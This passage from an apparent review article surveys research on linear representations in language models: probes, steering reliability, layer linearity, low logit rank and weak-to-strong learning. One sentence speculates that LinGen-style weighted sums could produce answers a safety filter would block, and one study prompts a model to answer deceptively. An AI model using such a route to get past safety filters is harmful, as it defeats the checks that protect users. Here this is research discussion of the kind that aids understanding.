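A value near 0 means that a fixed kernel accounts for nearly everything training changed. A value of 1 means that the linear model is no more accurate than assuming nothing changed. Dividing by the total change removes the ambiguity in the reinforcement-learning results. Training the expansion separately, as Fort and colleagues did, also matters because the final weights of the real run may depend on features the linear model could not have learned.

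For example, in the earlier network f(x) = v(x + w)², one update moved the output at x = −1 from 1 to 0.43. The linear prediction was 0.4, so the ratio there is about 0.06. At x = 1, the output moved from 1 to 2.35 and the prediction was 2, which gives a ratio of 0.26. The same update tripled the kernel value k(1, 1) from 5 to 15. With the same learning rate, the next correction at x = 1 would therefore be about three times too large, even though the first step looked fairly linear.

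Researchers should therefore calculate the ratio at several points during a run and decide beforehand the largest value they will accept. For pretraining, they could restart the linear model from a series of checkpoints and count the steps from each one until the ratio passes a limit such as 0.1. That would show how long a single kernel remains a good approximation at each stage of training.

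## What probes and interventions can establish

Supporters of claim A take a high probe score as a sign that the model organises its activations around the concept. Critics often accept the score but argue that the thousands of entries in an activation hold so many different functions of the text that some weighted sum of them could reproduce almost anything. Steering and other interventions can help settle this disagreement, but they also have problems.

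### Why random features can make a concept readable

Suppose a network receives a number x between 0 and 1 and turns it into 1,000 features, each of which is 1 if x exceeds that feature's random threshold and 0 otherwise. If each feature's weight equals the rise in x² between its threshold and the next one up, the weighted sum is a staircase that follows x² to within about 0.02. Other weights would produce a staircase for any other smooth function. Being able to read x² from these features with a probe is therefore no evidence that the network uses x².

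Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a general version of this argument, which they trace to work by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht in 2007. Suppose a concept equals a weighted average over every feature that the network could have drawn at random. A network with d random features holds a sample of them, and an average over the sample comes close to the full average. If no feature is larger than K, the expected squared error of the best linear readout is at most

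K²R²/d,

where R is a limit on the typical size of the weights. With K = 1 and R = 3, 900 random features bring the error down to 0.01.

The bound shows that suitable weights exist, but finding them may take a lot of labelled data. A bigger obstacle for language is that R grows as the concept becomes less smooth. Replacing a single word in "Paris is in France" can make it false, so truth is far from a smooth function of the raw text, and random features might need far more entries than any model has. Only experiments can show how much of a real probe's score comes from richness alone.

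### Three stricter tests

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property than readability, which they call a linear world model. Let z be the list of concept values, rescaled so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The activations f(x) can always be split as

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x),

where W is a matrix, μ is a constant and ε is whatever remains, uncorrelated with z. The network is a linear world model of these concepts if ε has little variance compared with Wz. In other words, the concepts must account for most of the variation in the activations. They propose three tests:

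- *Reverse fit.* Predict the activations from the concepts by linear regression and measure the share of the activations' variance that this explains.
- *Concentration.* Take the principal components along which the activations vary most, as many as there are concepts, and measure what share of each one's variance is linear in the concepts, on average.
- *Transfer.* Train a probe on inputs in one style and test it on inputs in another.

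The earlier regression on x and x² shows that the reverse fit and concentration can be low even when a probe is perfect. Let x be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the activation be (x, 3x²). A probe reads x exactly from the first entry. But the entries have variances of 2/3 and 2, and x² is uncorrelated with x here, so the reverse fit is only 1/4. The leading component is 3x², so the concentration is zero. If the activation is (x, x²) instead, the reverse fit rises to 3/4 and the concentration to 1, though the probe is no more accurate.

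A set of concepts can explain at most as much variance as the same number of leading principal components, so Kutluozen and colleagues also report the reverse fit as a share of this maximum. The maximum is 3/4 in both versions of the example. The reverse fit is a third of the maximum for the first activation and equal to it for the second.

### A simulation in which the answer is known

To check the tests, Kutluozen and colleagues built a network for which they knew the concepts, namely the two coordinates of a point in a square. They converted each point into 256 random cosines and passed these through a two-layer network. In some runs they trained the network, together with a linear readout, to report the coordinates. In others they left its weights random and fitted only a probe. The results for networks with 1,024 features were:

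| Network | Forward fit (probe) | Reverse fit | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.9935 | 1.000 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.7841 | 0.996 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |

In the transfer test, the probe was trained on points nearer the centre of the square and tested on points near the edge. At a width of about 100, random features already gave a nearly perfect probe, so the forward fit could not distinguish the three networks, but the reverse fit could. Concentration was less useful at this width because even the random network scored 0.71.

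Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, caused the difference between the two trained networks. If a coordinate changes an activation by only 0.01, the readout needs a weight of 100 to turn that into a change of 1, and weight decay penalizes such a large weight heavily. Training with weight decay therefore moved the coordinates into directions with high variance. A lower reverse fit can reflect the training settings, even when two networks have learned the same task equally well.

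This simulation favours linear world models, because the researchers trained the network to output exactly the concepts they later tested. Next-token prediction puts no comparable pressure on a model to represent sentiment or latitude with a large share of its variance.

### Pretrained vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then turned to six pretrained vision transformers. **They tested no language models.** Their main dataset consists of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, in an underwater style and a Wild West style. The concepts are 12 coordinates that give the positions of the figures. For DINOv3-B/16, a model that learned from images without labels, the averages over the two styles were:

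| Measure | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward fit | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse fit | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reverse fit as a share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when the probe moves to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The untrained network's forward fit of 0.66 supports the critics, since it had learned nothing about people or animals. But it did badly on everything else, so richness alone does not explain the pretrained model's results. The pretrained model is still far from a linear world model of these positions. As DINOv3 models got larger, the probes' forward fit rose from 0.855 to 0.914, but the reverse fit fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

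Photographs of faces showed a similar pattern, with the pretrained models reaching 28–36% of the ceiling and the untrained ones 7–11%. On dSprites, a simpler set of images showing plain shapes on an empty background, the untrained DINOv3 did better, with a reverse fit of 0.61 compared with 0.09 for the pretrained one. Position and size account for much of the variation in such images, so a random network whose representations stay close to the input can score well without having learned anything. The result also depends on how the concepts are turned into numbers. On another set of simple images, the pretrained model's reverse fit was 0.56 lower than the random network's under one coding and 0.08 higher under another.

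The weekday circle would cause the same difficulty in a language model. Day numbers from 0 to 6 predict points on the circle poorly, while the circle's two coordinates predict them perfectly.

More importantly, claim A doesn't require a concept to account for much variance. In superposition, thousands of concepts share the activations, and each may account for a tiny part of the total. Suppose sentiment has a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance, while the largest component accounts for 20%. Sentiment then reaches only 0.5% of its ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A low reverse fit shows that a concept is not one of the main axes of the activations, but the concept may still have a direction.

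### How much variance concepts have in language models

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used regressions to predict activations from linguistic features in BERT, an older text model, and in several speech models. In BERT, grammatical features helped to predict the activations even when the regression already had a vector for each word, although the word vectors contributed more. Grammar probes on BERT are therefore not just picking up which word is present. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, however, probes could still read speech sounds from the top layers, even though those sounds explained a negligible share of the variance there.

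*From Stories to Features* compared roughly 1,000 directions per layer on 32 stories not used to extract its concept vectors. Activations varied more from token to token along the concept vectors than along random directions. This fits the view that concepts are somewhat prominent in the activations, though activations can vary along a direction for reasons unrelated to its label.

*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports that in 17 language models, the directions for word-level concepts lay mostly where the model's output token vectors u vary little. In 13 of the models, they did so more than random directions of the same length. This variance is among the token vectors, not among the activations h. This result and the apparently opposite one above can both be true if a concept varies a great deal across texts in directions that have little immediate effect on the logits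 h·u. A concept can then be easy to read but hard to use for steering at the last layer.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Probes can also succeed by memorising words. A probe for parts of speech may learn that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb without detecting any grammatical information that the model has computed. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. A researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. The first probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the second's. If a part-of-speech probe gets 95% right and its control gets 80%, the selectivity is 15 percentage points.

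A control task addresses only part of the critics' worry, because it tests only what the probe can memorise. If a rich feature map gives similar words similar features, words with similar features may share a real category such as "noun" but not a random label. The probe would then have high selectivity even if the model had never organised its activations around nouns.

Probing an untrained copy of the model is a more direct check on richness. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that probes on randomly initialised language models do surprisingly well. The gap between trained and untrained models was clearer when it measured the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, which reflects both how accurate the probe is and how hard it is to learn. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes on untrained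 models did better than always guessing the most common label but much worse than probes on trained models. Their accuracy matched that of probes on the untrained models' input embeddings, so the random layers had added nothing useful.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran this check on newer models. Its detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.68 (0.5 is chance) on untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, and between 0.76 and 0.84 on the trained versions. Before training, only Mistral had any features that passed the paper's threshold of 0.75 (11 of 175). This is good evidence that training adds readable concepts, but weaker evidence about probes, because the method looks for concepts in the raw entries of the activations without fitting any weights, and so gains less from a rich feature map than a probe would.

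### Reading a concept and using it

Training can put a concept into a model's activations without the model using it for a given behaviour. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested, the distance between brackets, and which open bracket had to close next. When the researchers removed the directions for depth and distance, the models did the task almost as well as before. Performance collapsed when they blocked the attention link used to find the next bracket to close.

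In a full-sized language model the separation is less clean. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B after telling the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed the model's answer to 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

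When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features versus 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore have some influence, since random features scored only 1%. Part of the problem is that a probe can align closely with a feature that is rarely active. When the researchers also accounted for how active each feature was, removing 16 features changed 17.6% of answers.

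A gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's doesn't always mean that the concept is useless, since later parts of the network may not have learned to express it yet. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B after 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model favoured "is" over "are". When the researchers combined the same final activation with the token vectors from the end of training, "are" scored higher. The activation already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the model's token vectors at that step did not yet convert it into the right verb. A gap can also persist after training. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a 14-billion-weight model in which a probe for a grammatical relation was right every time, while the model's answers were right 79.2% of the time.

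Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, propose a measure that falls between probing and intervention. They calculate the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activations, then the fraction of its squared length that lies in the directions a probe uses. For a probe that uses 16 of 2,048 dimensions, the fraction expected by chance is 0.8%. A measured fraction of 3.1% would be a fourfold enrichment, or 2 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. They then subtract the same quantity for a control task.

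Across 12 linguistic and statistical concepts in Pythia-1B, the loss was more sensitive to a concept's direction than to its controls in 90% of measurements from step 64 of training onwards, compared with 59% in the first 32 steps. However, these measurements use gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes, and the loss may be sensitive to a direction because another concept shares it.

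### How reliable steering is

Steering is a more direct test than probing of whether a model uses a representation, but a good average effect can hide failures on many inputs. For example, if steering raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 2 for half of the inputs and lowers them by 1 for the other half, the average effect is +0.5.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with 40 datasets, most of them about a trait or opinion that a chat model might express. Each question had two possible answers, and they computed steering vectors from the average difference between the activations for the two. They applied the vectors at seven strengths and measured, for each input, how fast the log-odds of the target answer rose with strength. On several datasets, steering made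 the target answer less likely for almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled "A" or "B", even though they had balanced the labels when computing the vectors.

The failures were fairly consistent across models. Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steerability under the original prompt also predicted steerability under changed instructions, with a correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Tan and colleagues point out that this kind of transfer matters for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds only if the same direction works everywhere. Any smooth function looks linear if the changes are small enough, so success on familiar prompts is evidence only of local linearity.

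A vector that steers a model the wrong way on half of its inputs could still represent something real. In the Othello model, for example, adding the "mine" direction shifts the model's representation of a disc towards black on Black's turns and towards white on White's. Someone using this vector to steer colour would fail on half of the positions, although both underlying concepts have directions.

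Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to predict where steering will fail by studying 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates a non-linear representation. Several linear concepts grouped under one label would produce the same pattern, so the results are consistent with both explanations.

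*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) also finds that simple measures of separation correlate strongly with steering success, even after controlling for layer and dataset. This seems to conflict with *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which found no such relationship for the distance between positive and negative examples. The choice of measure may explain the conflict, because how well two groups separate depends on their spread as well as the distance between them. Two groups whose averages are 2 apart are easy to separate if each has a spread of 0.5, but groups whose averages are 4 apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 4.

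Results still vary a good deal from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between specific terms and more general ones in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The accuracy of linear readouts ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. A separate score for how well the same directions controlled the model's predictions was between 0.35 and 0.7 in most settings. In Qwen3 14B, the readouts were often reasonably accurate, but the directions had only weak control over the model's predictions.

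Successful steering doesn't rule out the critics' explanation either. At the last layer, steering works even on random features, because adding a vector there shifts a linear readout by the same amount for every input. Steering is more informative when it is done at an earlier layer, since later layers could have blocked or altered its effect, and when random directions of the same size have no such effect.

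### What rich features would mean for claim B

Critics argue that probes succeed only because the activations are rich. This explanation weakens claim A, but it fits the view of language models as kernel machines that underlies claim B, because a rich feature map with a linear readout is kernel regression.

Claim B also needs the kernel to stay fixed while the model learns, but pretraining must have improved the feature map, because concepts are more readable in trained language models than in untrained ones. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) shows that transformers can produce grammatical, though largely nonsensical, text when only their embeddings are trained. But training the input embeddings changes what the random layers receive, so this isn't regression on fixed features either.

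Conversely, the strongest support for claim A would be evidence that training moves concepts into the leading directions of the activations. This happened in the simulation with weight decay, where the two leading components held 25% of the variance before training and more than 99% afterwards. A change that large would count against a fixed kernel during pretraining, as the results of Yang and colleagues do.

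### A test that would decide for language models

A decisive experiment would apply these tests to a language model with public training checkpoints, such as Pythia or OLMo. Researchers would write several thousand short texts that vary a dozen properties independently, including tense, sentiment, place and whether a statement is true. They would write each text in two styles, perhaps as a news report and as a chat message. They would leave some combinations of properties, such as false statements about the past, out of the probes' training data.

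The comparison needs random features from an untrained copy of the model and from a network that passes the trained input embeddings through random layers of the same width. The second network shows how much rich features can achieve once similar words have similar vectors. Researchers would fit probes with control tasks on the trained model and both random networks, measure the reverse fit against its ceiling, and test the probes on the other style and on the missing combinations. In the trained model, they would also use vectors from the first style to steer texts in the second and report the share of inputs that move the right way, with random directions of equally large variance as the control.

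If the random layers matched the trained model on new styles and combinations, successful probes would be evidence only of a rich feature map. If the trained model did much better, and its vectors also steered nearly every input in the new style, the concept would have a direction that the model uses, even if that direction accounted for only a tiny share of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues predict that vectors from representations that fail their tests will steer well on familiar inputs but badly on new styles and combinations. The answer may differ between concepts, so researchers should set each concept's pass mark in advance, as Lee and colleagues' definition requires.

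## How much of a language model's behaviour is linear

Even if every concept in a language model passed every test for being represented as a direction that the model uses, each could still be one small part of a computation that is far from linear.

### A lamp with three switches

Suppose a text mentions a lamp that is on, then reports whether someone pressed each of three switches. Each press toggles the lamp. Let xᵢ be −1 if someone pressed switch i and 1 if no one did. The lamp ends up on if x₁x₂x₃ = 1 and off if x₁x₂x₃ = −1.

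A network can compute this in two layers, starting from the activation (x₁, x₂, x₃, 0, 0). The first layer writes x₁x₂ into the fourth entry, and the second multiplies that by x₃ and writes the result into the fifth. Each multiplication needs only two ordinary neurons, because ab = |a + b| − 1 when a and b are both 1 or −1.

Claim A holds perfectly in this network. Every concept it has computed so far has its own direction, a probe can read each one exactly, and changing the fourth entry from 1 to −1 after the first layer reverses the answer. But no linear function of the three inputs predicts the lamp better than a constant. Across the eight possible texts, the lamp is on half the time whether or not a given switch is pressed, so the best linear prediction is always 0. So Millidge can call networks mostly linear in their features and still deny that the mapping from input to output is linear.

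### Layers that look almost linear

A result from 2024 seemed to point the other way. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how well a single matrix could convert the activations before a layer into the activations after it. They collected both sets of activations in tables X and Y, subtracted the averages, scaled each table to a total length of 1 and calculated

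1 − (the smallest possible value of ‖XA − Y‖² over all matrices A).

The score is the share of the variation in Y that a linear map can reproduce. It was close to 1 in every model tested, including members of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, with a reported typical value of 0.99.

Much of that score comes from the residual stream, because a linear map can reproduce whatever passes through a layer unchanged. Suppose the lamp has 99 switches and people press them at random. The network then needs 98 layers, each multiplying in one more switch. The first layer adds one new entry to the 99 that already vary, and no weighted sum of those 99 helps predict it, so the layer scores 99/100. Later layers score slightly higher. Every layer is therefore at least 99% linear by this measure, yet no weighted sum of the switches helps predict the lamp's final state.

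Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The updates in their models were short compared with the residual stream, and the scores fell significantly when they tested the updates alone. They also point out that nearly linear layers can combine into a non-linear whole, and that in some layers of OPT-1.3B the linear map made unusually large errors on a few tokens. An earlier study of BERT, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), fitted linear maps to the non-linear part of the model's activations, which left 30–60% of the variance unexplained.

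The pruning experiments are better evidence, because they measure the effect on the model's output. Removing a few of the most linear layers, or replacing them with fitted linear maps, did little damage. This shows that some layers are nearly dispensable, but not that all the layers could be replaced at once.

Linearity fell gradually during pretraining, then rose during fine-tuning in all 28 combinations of model and task, by 0.004 to 0.38 when measured on the updates alone. The rise is not evidence that fine-tuning is lazy, because this is linearity in the activations, not in the weights.

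### An exact linear system for one input

For a single text, one can rewrite the whole computation as a linear system with no loss of accuracy. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, did this for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion weights. If x₁, …, x_k are the vectors that the model looks up for the tokens of the text, its final activation is

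y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_kx_k,

with one matrix J per token. The relative error is below 10⁻¹³, which is little more than rounding error.

Three kinds of operation in these models are not linear. Each of them multiplies a vector by something that itself depends on the input, and Golden freezes that factor at the value it takes for the text in question:

- *Normalisation* divides an activation by a measure of its size. With the size frozen, this is division by a constant.
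- *Gates* let a signal through in part. One common gate computes x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. With the sigmoid frozen, the gate multiplies x by a constant.
- *Attention* adds up vectors from earlier positions, weighted by a softmax. With the weights frozen, this is an ordinary weighted sum.

The matrices are then the derivatives of the output with respect to the input vectors, calculated as if the frozen factors were constants.

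At x = 2, for example, the sigmoid is 0.88, so the gate's output is 1.76. The frozen gate, 0.88x, also gives 1.76 at x = 2, but at x = −2 it gives −1.76, while the real gate gives −0.24. Golden has to freeze the factors first because multiplying the ordinary derivative by x does not reproduce the gate's output, even at x = 2. The derivative there is 1.09, which gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

The tiny error confirms that Golden's matrices follow the computation the model performed on that text, so it makes sense to look inside them. It is not evidence that the model is linear, because the same method works for x², which is not linear. If we write x² as x times x and freeze the first factor at 3, we get the line 3x, which is exactly right at x = 3 and wrong almost everywhere else. More generally, for any non-zero input and any output, some matrix maps the input to the output.

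To do that, Golden splits each matrix into pairs of singular vectors. Each pair has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix links them. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest input directions were close to the vectors for "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to those for some tokens with no clear connection to the text. The strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". In Qwen 3 14B, which predicts "only", words about bridges, highways and exits were recognisable from about layer 25.

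A few directions account for most of the matrix's effect. The sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them is 1 if a single pair of directions accounts for the whole effect. Over 100 short phrases, this ratio averaged 1.06 for the first token in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. But a matrix with a single pair can always produce the right output for one text, so these ratios don't show that the models' behaviour has only one or two dimensions.

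Golden also applied a matrix computed for one text to another text. He computed a matrix for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B and mixed it into the activations for "Here is a painting of the", which made the model write about the Golden Gate Bridge. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models. The matrix steered Qwen's output but did not predict what Qwen would have written without it. If one singular value dominates, the matrix produces nearly the same vector for any input, much like an ordinary steering vector.

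A separate linear system for every text is not a linear model of behaviour, because finding the matrices for a new text requires running the model on it, which already gives the answer. All the non-linearity is in the rule that determines the matrices. Golden accepts this, and reports that the matrices become extremely different even a short distance from the original input. Hernandez and colleagues used a harder test. They fitted one linear map for each relation, such as musician and instrument, and used the same map for every subject. Because a fixed map can fail this test, as happened for about half of the relations, the successes are informative.

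### A table of histories and continuations

The work on low logit rank applies this stricter test to a model's outputs. Golowich and colleagues built tables in which each row represents a history h, the beginning of a text, and each column represents a continuation f paired with a possible next token z. Each entry is the logit of z after the model reads h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. With enough columns, a row is enough to work out how the model would continue h.

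The table has rank at most d if we can assign a vector φ(h) of d numbers to each history h and a vector ψ(f, z) of d numbers to each column (f, z) so that every entry is the dot product φ(h)·ψ(f, z).

If the continuation is empty, the rank can't exceed the number of entries in the activation, because the softmax formula makes each logit the inner product of an activation and a token vector. This limit seems to have little effect on how accurate the predictions can be. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that a table of rank 2,560 could match the real next-token frequencies in a sample of text far better than any of the trained models it tested, though it doesn't establish whether this would hold for larger samples.

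The guarantee does not hold for longer continuations. Suppose the history sets a four-digit code, the continuation enters a code, and the model should say "correct" only if the two match. The 10,000 rows for "correct", one for each code set, then each have a single high entry in a different column, so no row is a weighted sum of the others and the rank is 10,000. With a six-digit code, the rank would be a million. Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) also note that the extended table need not have low rank in the worst case (*ReFoRM Reading Group*, slides for a Stanford seminar).

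The lamp is at the opposite extreme. If the history covers the first two switches and the continuation covers the third, the log-odds of "on" over "off" are proportional to (x₁x₂) × x₃, so the table has rank 1, with φ(h) = x₁x₂. Logit rank can therefore be low even when the outputs are highly non-linear in the text. Low rank requires only that the history affect everything that follows through a limited number of quantities, and that the logits be linear in those quantities.

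### How low the rank is

To measure the rank, Golowich and colleagues took up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations from different Wikipedia passages. They kept only the 50 likeliest next tokens after each continuation, since the full table would have had about ten trillion entries. They then calculated the table's singular values, which show how much each further dimension adds. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with these exponents:

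| Model | α |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.561 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1B | 0.565 |
| Llama-1B | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1B before training | 0.374 |

If the value is above 1/2, any given accuracy can be reached with a fixed rank however large the table grows, while below 1/2 the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. The structure isn't simply a product of the transformer architecture, since training moved OLMo-1B across this threshold and Mamba, which is not a transformer, shows the structure too.

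The exponents are only slightly above the threshold, though. Above it, the error remaining at rank r shrinks in proportion to r^(1/2 − α), so halving the error for OLMo-1B would take about 86,000 times the rank. The exponents also tended to fall slightly as the tables grew. Golowich and colleagues suspect that this comes from the first few singular values, but a drop of 0.04 would reverse the conclusion for OLMo-7B.

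*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, measured the average error in the logits directly. For OLMo2-1B, the error fell roughly as 1/d^0.1 for ranks d between 5 and 500, and it hardly depended on the size of the table. At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the rank. A modest number of dimensions captures a large part of the table, but the rest is spread over a great many more dimensions.

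The result may not cover all of a model's behaviour. The histories and continuations came from different passages, so most of the combinations were jumbled text. Continuations that depend on a specific detail of the history, as with the code, may be much rarer in such text than in ordinary use.

### Writing from unrelated prompts

LinGen is the method with which Golowich and colleagues answered one prompt from a weighted sum of the model's outputs on others. On OLMo-1B, it worked as follows:

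1. Take a target prompt and 40,000 other histories.
2. Use linear regression to find weights with which the rows of the 40,000 histories add up to the target's row, over 10,000 continuations.
3. Append the text written so far to each of the 40,000 histories, run the model on all of them, add up the logits with the same weights, and sample the next token. Repeat for each token.

In a harder version, they shuffled the tokens among the histories, and among the continuations used for fitting, until both were nonsense. The table shows the KL divergence (lower is better) from OLMo-1B's predictions with the real prompt, summed over 15 tokens.

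| Method | Ordinary histories | Nonsense histories |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen, weights fitted to the first next token only | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1B limited to the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| OLMo-1B before its final stage of training | 6.46 | 6.55 |

LinGen came closer to the finished model than an earlier version of that model did. Even with nonsense histories, it continued an article about an Oklahoma radio station by saying that the station "is locally owned by Quad Cities Radio". In the second row, weights fitted to a single next token soon stopped working, which shows that this result doesn't follow from the low rank guaranteed by the softmax.

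This tests the weights on new inputs, because the regression did not use these continuations. However, fitting the weights requires running the model on the target prompt with all 10,000 continuations, so LinGen avoids the prompt only while generating text. Each term in the weighted sum also requires a full run of OLMo-1B, including all its non-linear computation. Golowich and colleagues expect that one could fit the weights on another model instead, because different models share many linear relationships between histories. If so, someone might get an answer to a prompt that a safety filter would block, but Golowich and colleagues have not tested this.

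### From low rank to a linear proxy

Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model has logit rank at most d exactly when it is equivalent to a much simpler machine, a version of the input-switched affine network. The machine's state is a list of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix specific to that token and its position, and another matrix turns the state into logits. For the lamp, the state can be a single number that starts at 1. A pressed switch multiplies it by −1, and an untouched one by 1. Each step is linear in the state, but the tokens' matrices are multiplied together, so the machine can compute functions that are far from linear in the text.

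Such a machine can still be very hard to learn from examples. If only some of the lamp's switches are connected, the text doesn't include which ones, and the reported final state is sometimes wrong, learning the machine is the noisy parity problem. A state of two numbers is enough to represent the machine, but cryptographers assume that no efficient method can find the connected switches from samples when there are many. Low logit rank therefore can't by itself explain how language models learn from text.

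Learning becomes feasible if the learner can submit any text and see the logits. The algorithm keeps a list of histories and samples new ones from the model. It adds a new history whenever that history's row isn't a weighted sum of the rows on the list. If the rank is d, the list for each position stops growing at about d entries. The algorithm then works out each token's matrix from how the rows change when that token is appended. For models with exactly low rank, the time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary, the length of the text and the accuracy required.

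The second paper extends the guarantee to models whose rank is only approximately low. The extended guarantee requires the error to fall as 1/d^C for some large constant C, but the measured exponent is about 0.1. Mehrotra and colleagues call this gap a caveat and mention parallel work that relaxes the condition. Golowich and colleagues ran a small demonstration of a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories. The rank-4,000 copy produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "looked down the newspaper".

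Low logit rank leads to a linear proxy more directly than linear concepts do. It is a property of the model's behaviour, so the argument no longer needs step 2, the inference from linear concepts to linear behaviour. It also doesn't require naming a concept or choosing a layer, and the error is measured in the predictions that the proxy is supposed to reproduce.

However, it produces a proxy only for the finished model, not for its training. The learner can request logits for any text, like someone copying a model through its public interface, whereas pretraining has only the text. The proxy may also be no simpler than the original. With a state of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one unrestricted matrix per token would require 1.6 trillion entries, more than a thousand times the number of weights in OLMo-1B.

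### One linear summary for many inputs

To show that a linear summary holds across inputs, researchers have to derive it from one set of texts and test it, unchanged, on another. They could average Golden's matrices over some texts of a single kind, such as questions about capitals, and check whether the average predicts the model's answers to new questions of that kind. For the nearly linear layers, they could replace many layers at once with matrices fitted on one collection of text, then measure how much worse the model performs on a different collection.

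The claim that language models have low logit rank is the broadest, so it should be tested most thoroughly. Researchers could learn a state machine from queries about encyclopaedia text, freeze its matrices, and compare its next-token probabilities with the language model's on conversations, computer code and mathematics. The continuations should run to hundreds of tokens instead of 15. A small language model with the same number of adjustable weights would be a fair baseline.

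They should also report errors separately for texts in which the continuation depends on one detail of the history. In the four-digit code example, a proxy that always answered "incorrect" would be right for 9,999 of the 10,000 combinations, so its average error would be very low even though it had learned nothing about codes.

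## Whether linear models predict what language models do

A linear model can be a useful proxy for a language model if its predictions are accurate, even if nobody knows why they are. The fairest test is to make the predictions before training the language model. Researchers have come closest to this in fine-tuning, where the model already has features from pretraining and a kernel can be computed before fine-tuning starts.

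### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, a team at OpenAI led by Collin Burns fine-tuned GPT-4 using only labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, including its mistaken ones. GPT-4 still did nearly 20% better than the weaker model on language tasks. This effect is called weak-to-strong generalization.

Xue and colleagues use their theory of linear heads on fixed features to work out when a student model can learn successfully from a teacher model's labels. The teacher learns from true labels and the student from the teacher's labels, both by ridge regression. The theory predicts the gap between this student and the same model trained on true labels.

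Let K be the table of kernel values for n training inputs and y the list of true labels. Ridge regression turns y into the fitted values Py, where

P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

and β is the strength of the penalty. If a pattern of labels is an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue μ, then P multiplies it by μ/(μ + β). With β = 0.1, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps 90% of its size, and one with an eigenvalue of 0.01 keeps 9%. Xue and colleagues compute K from the main components of the activations only, meaning those that a sample of this size estimates reliably. The remaining components can help a model fit its training data, but under the theory's assumptions they hardly affect its predictions on new inputs.

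If P_w belongs to the weak teacher and P_s to the strong student, the average squared gap is approximately

‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖²/n.

The term (I − P_w)y is the teacher's error. Multiplying it by P_s keeps only the part that the student's main components can express, which is the part the student copies.

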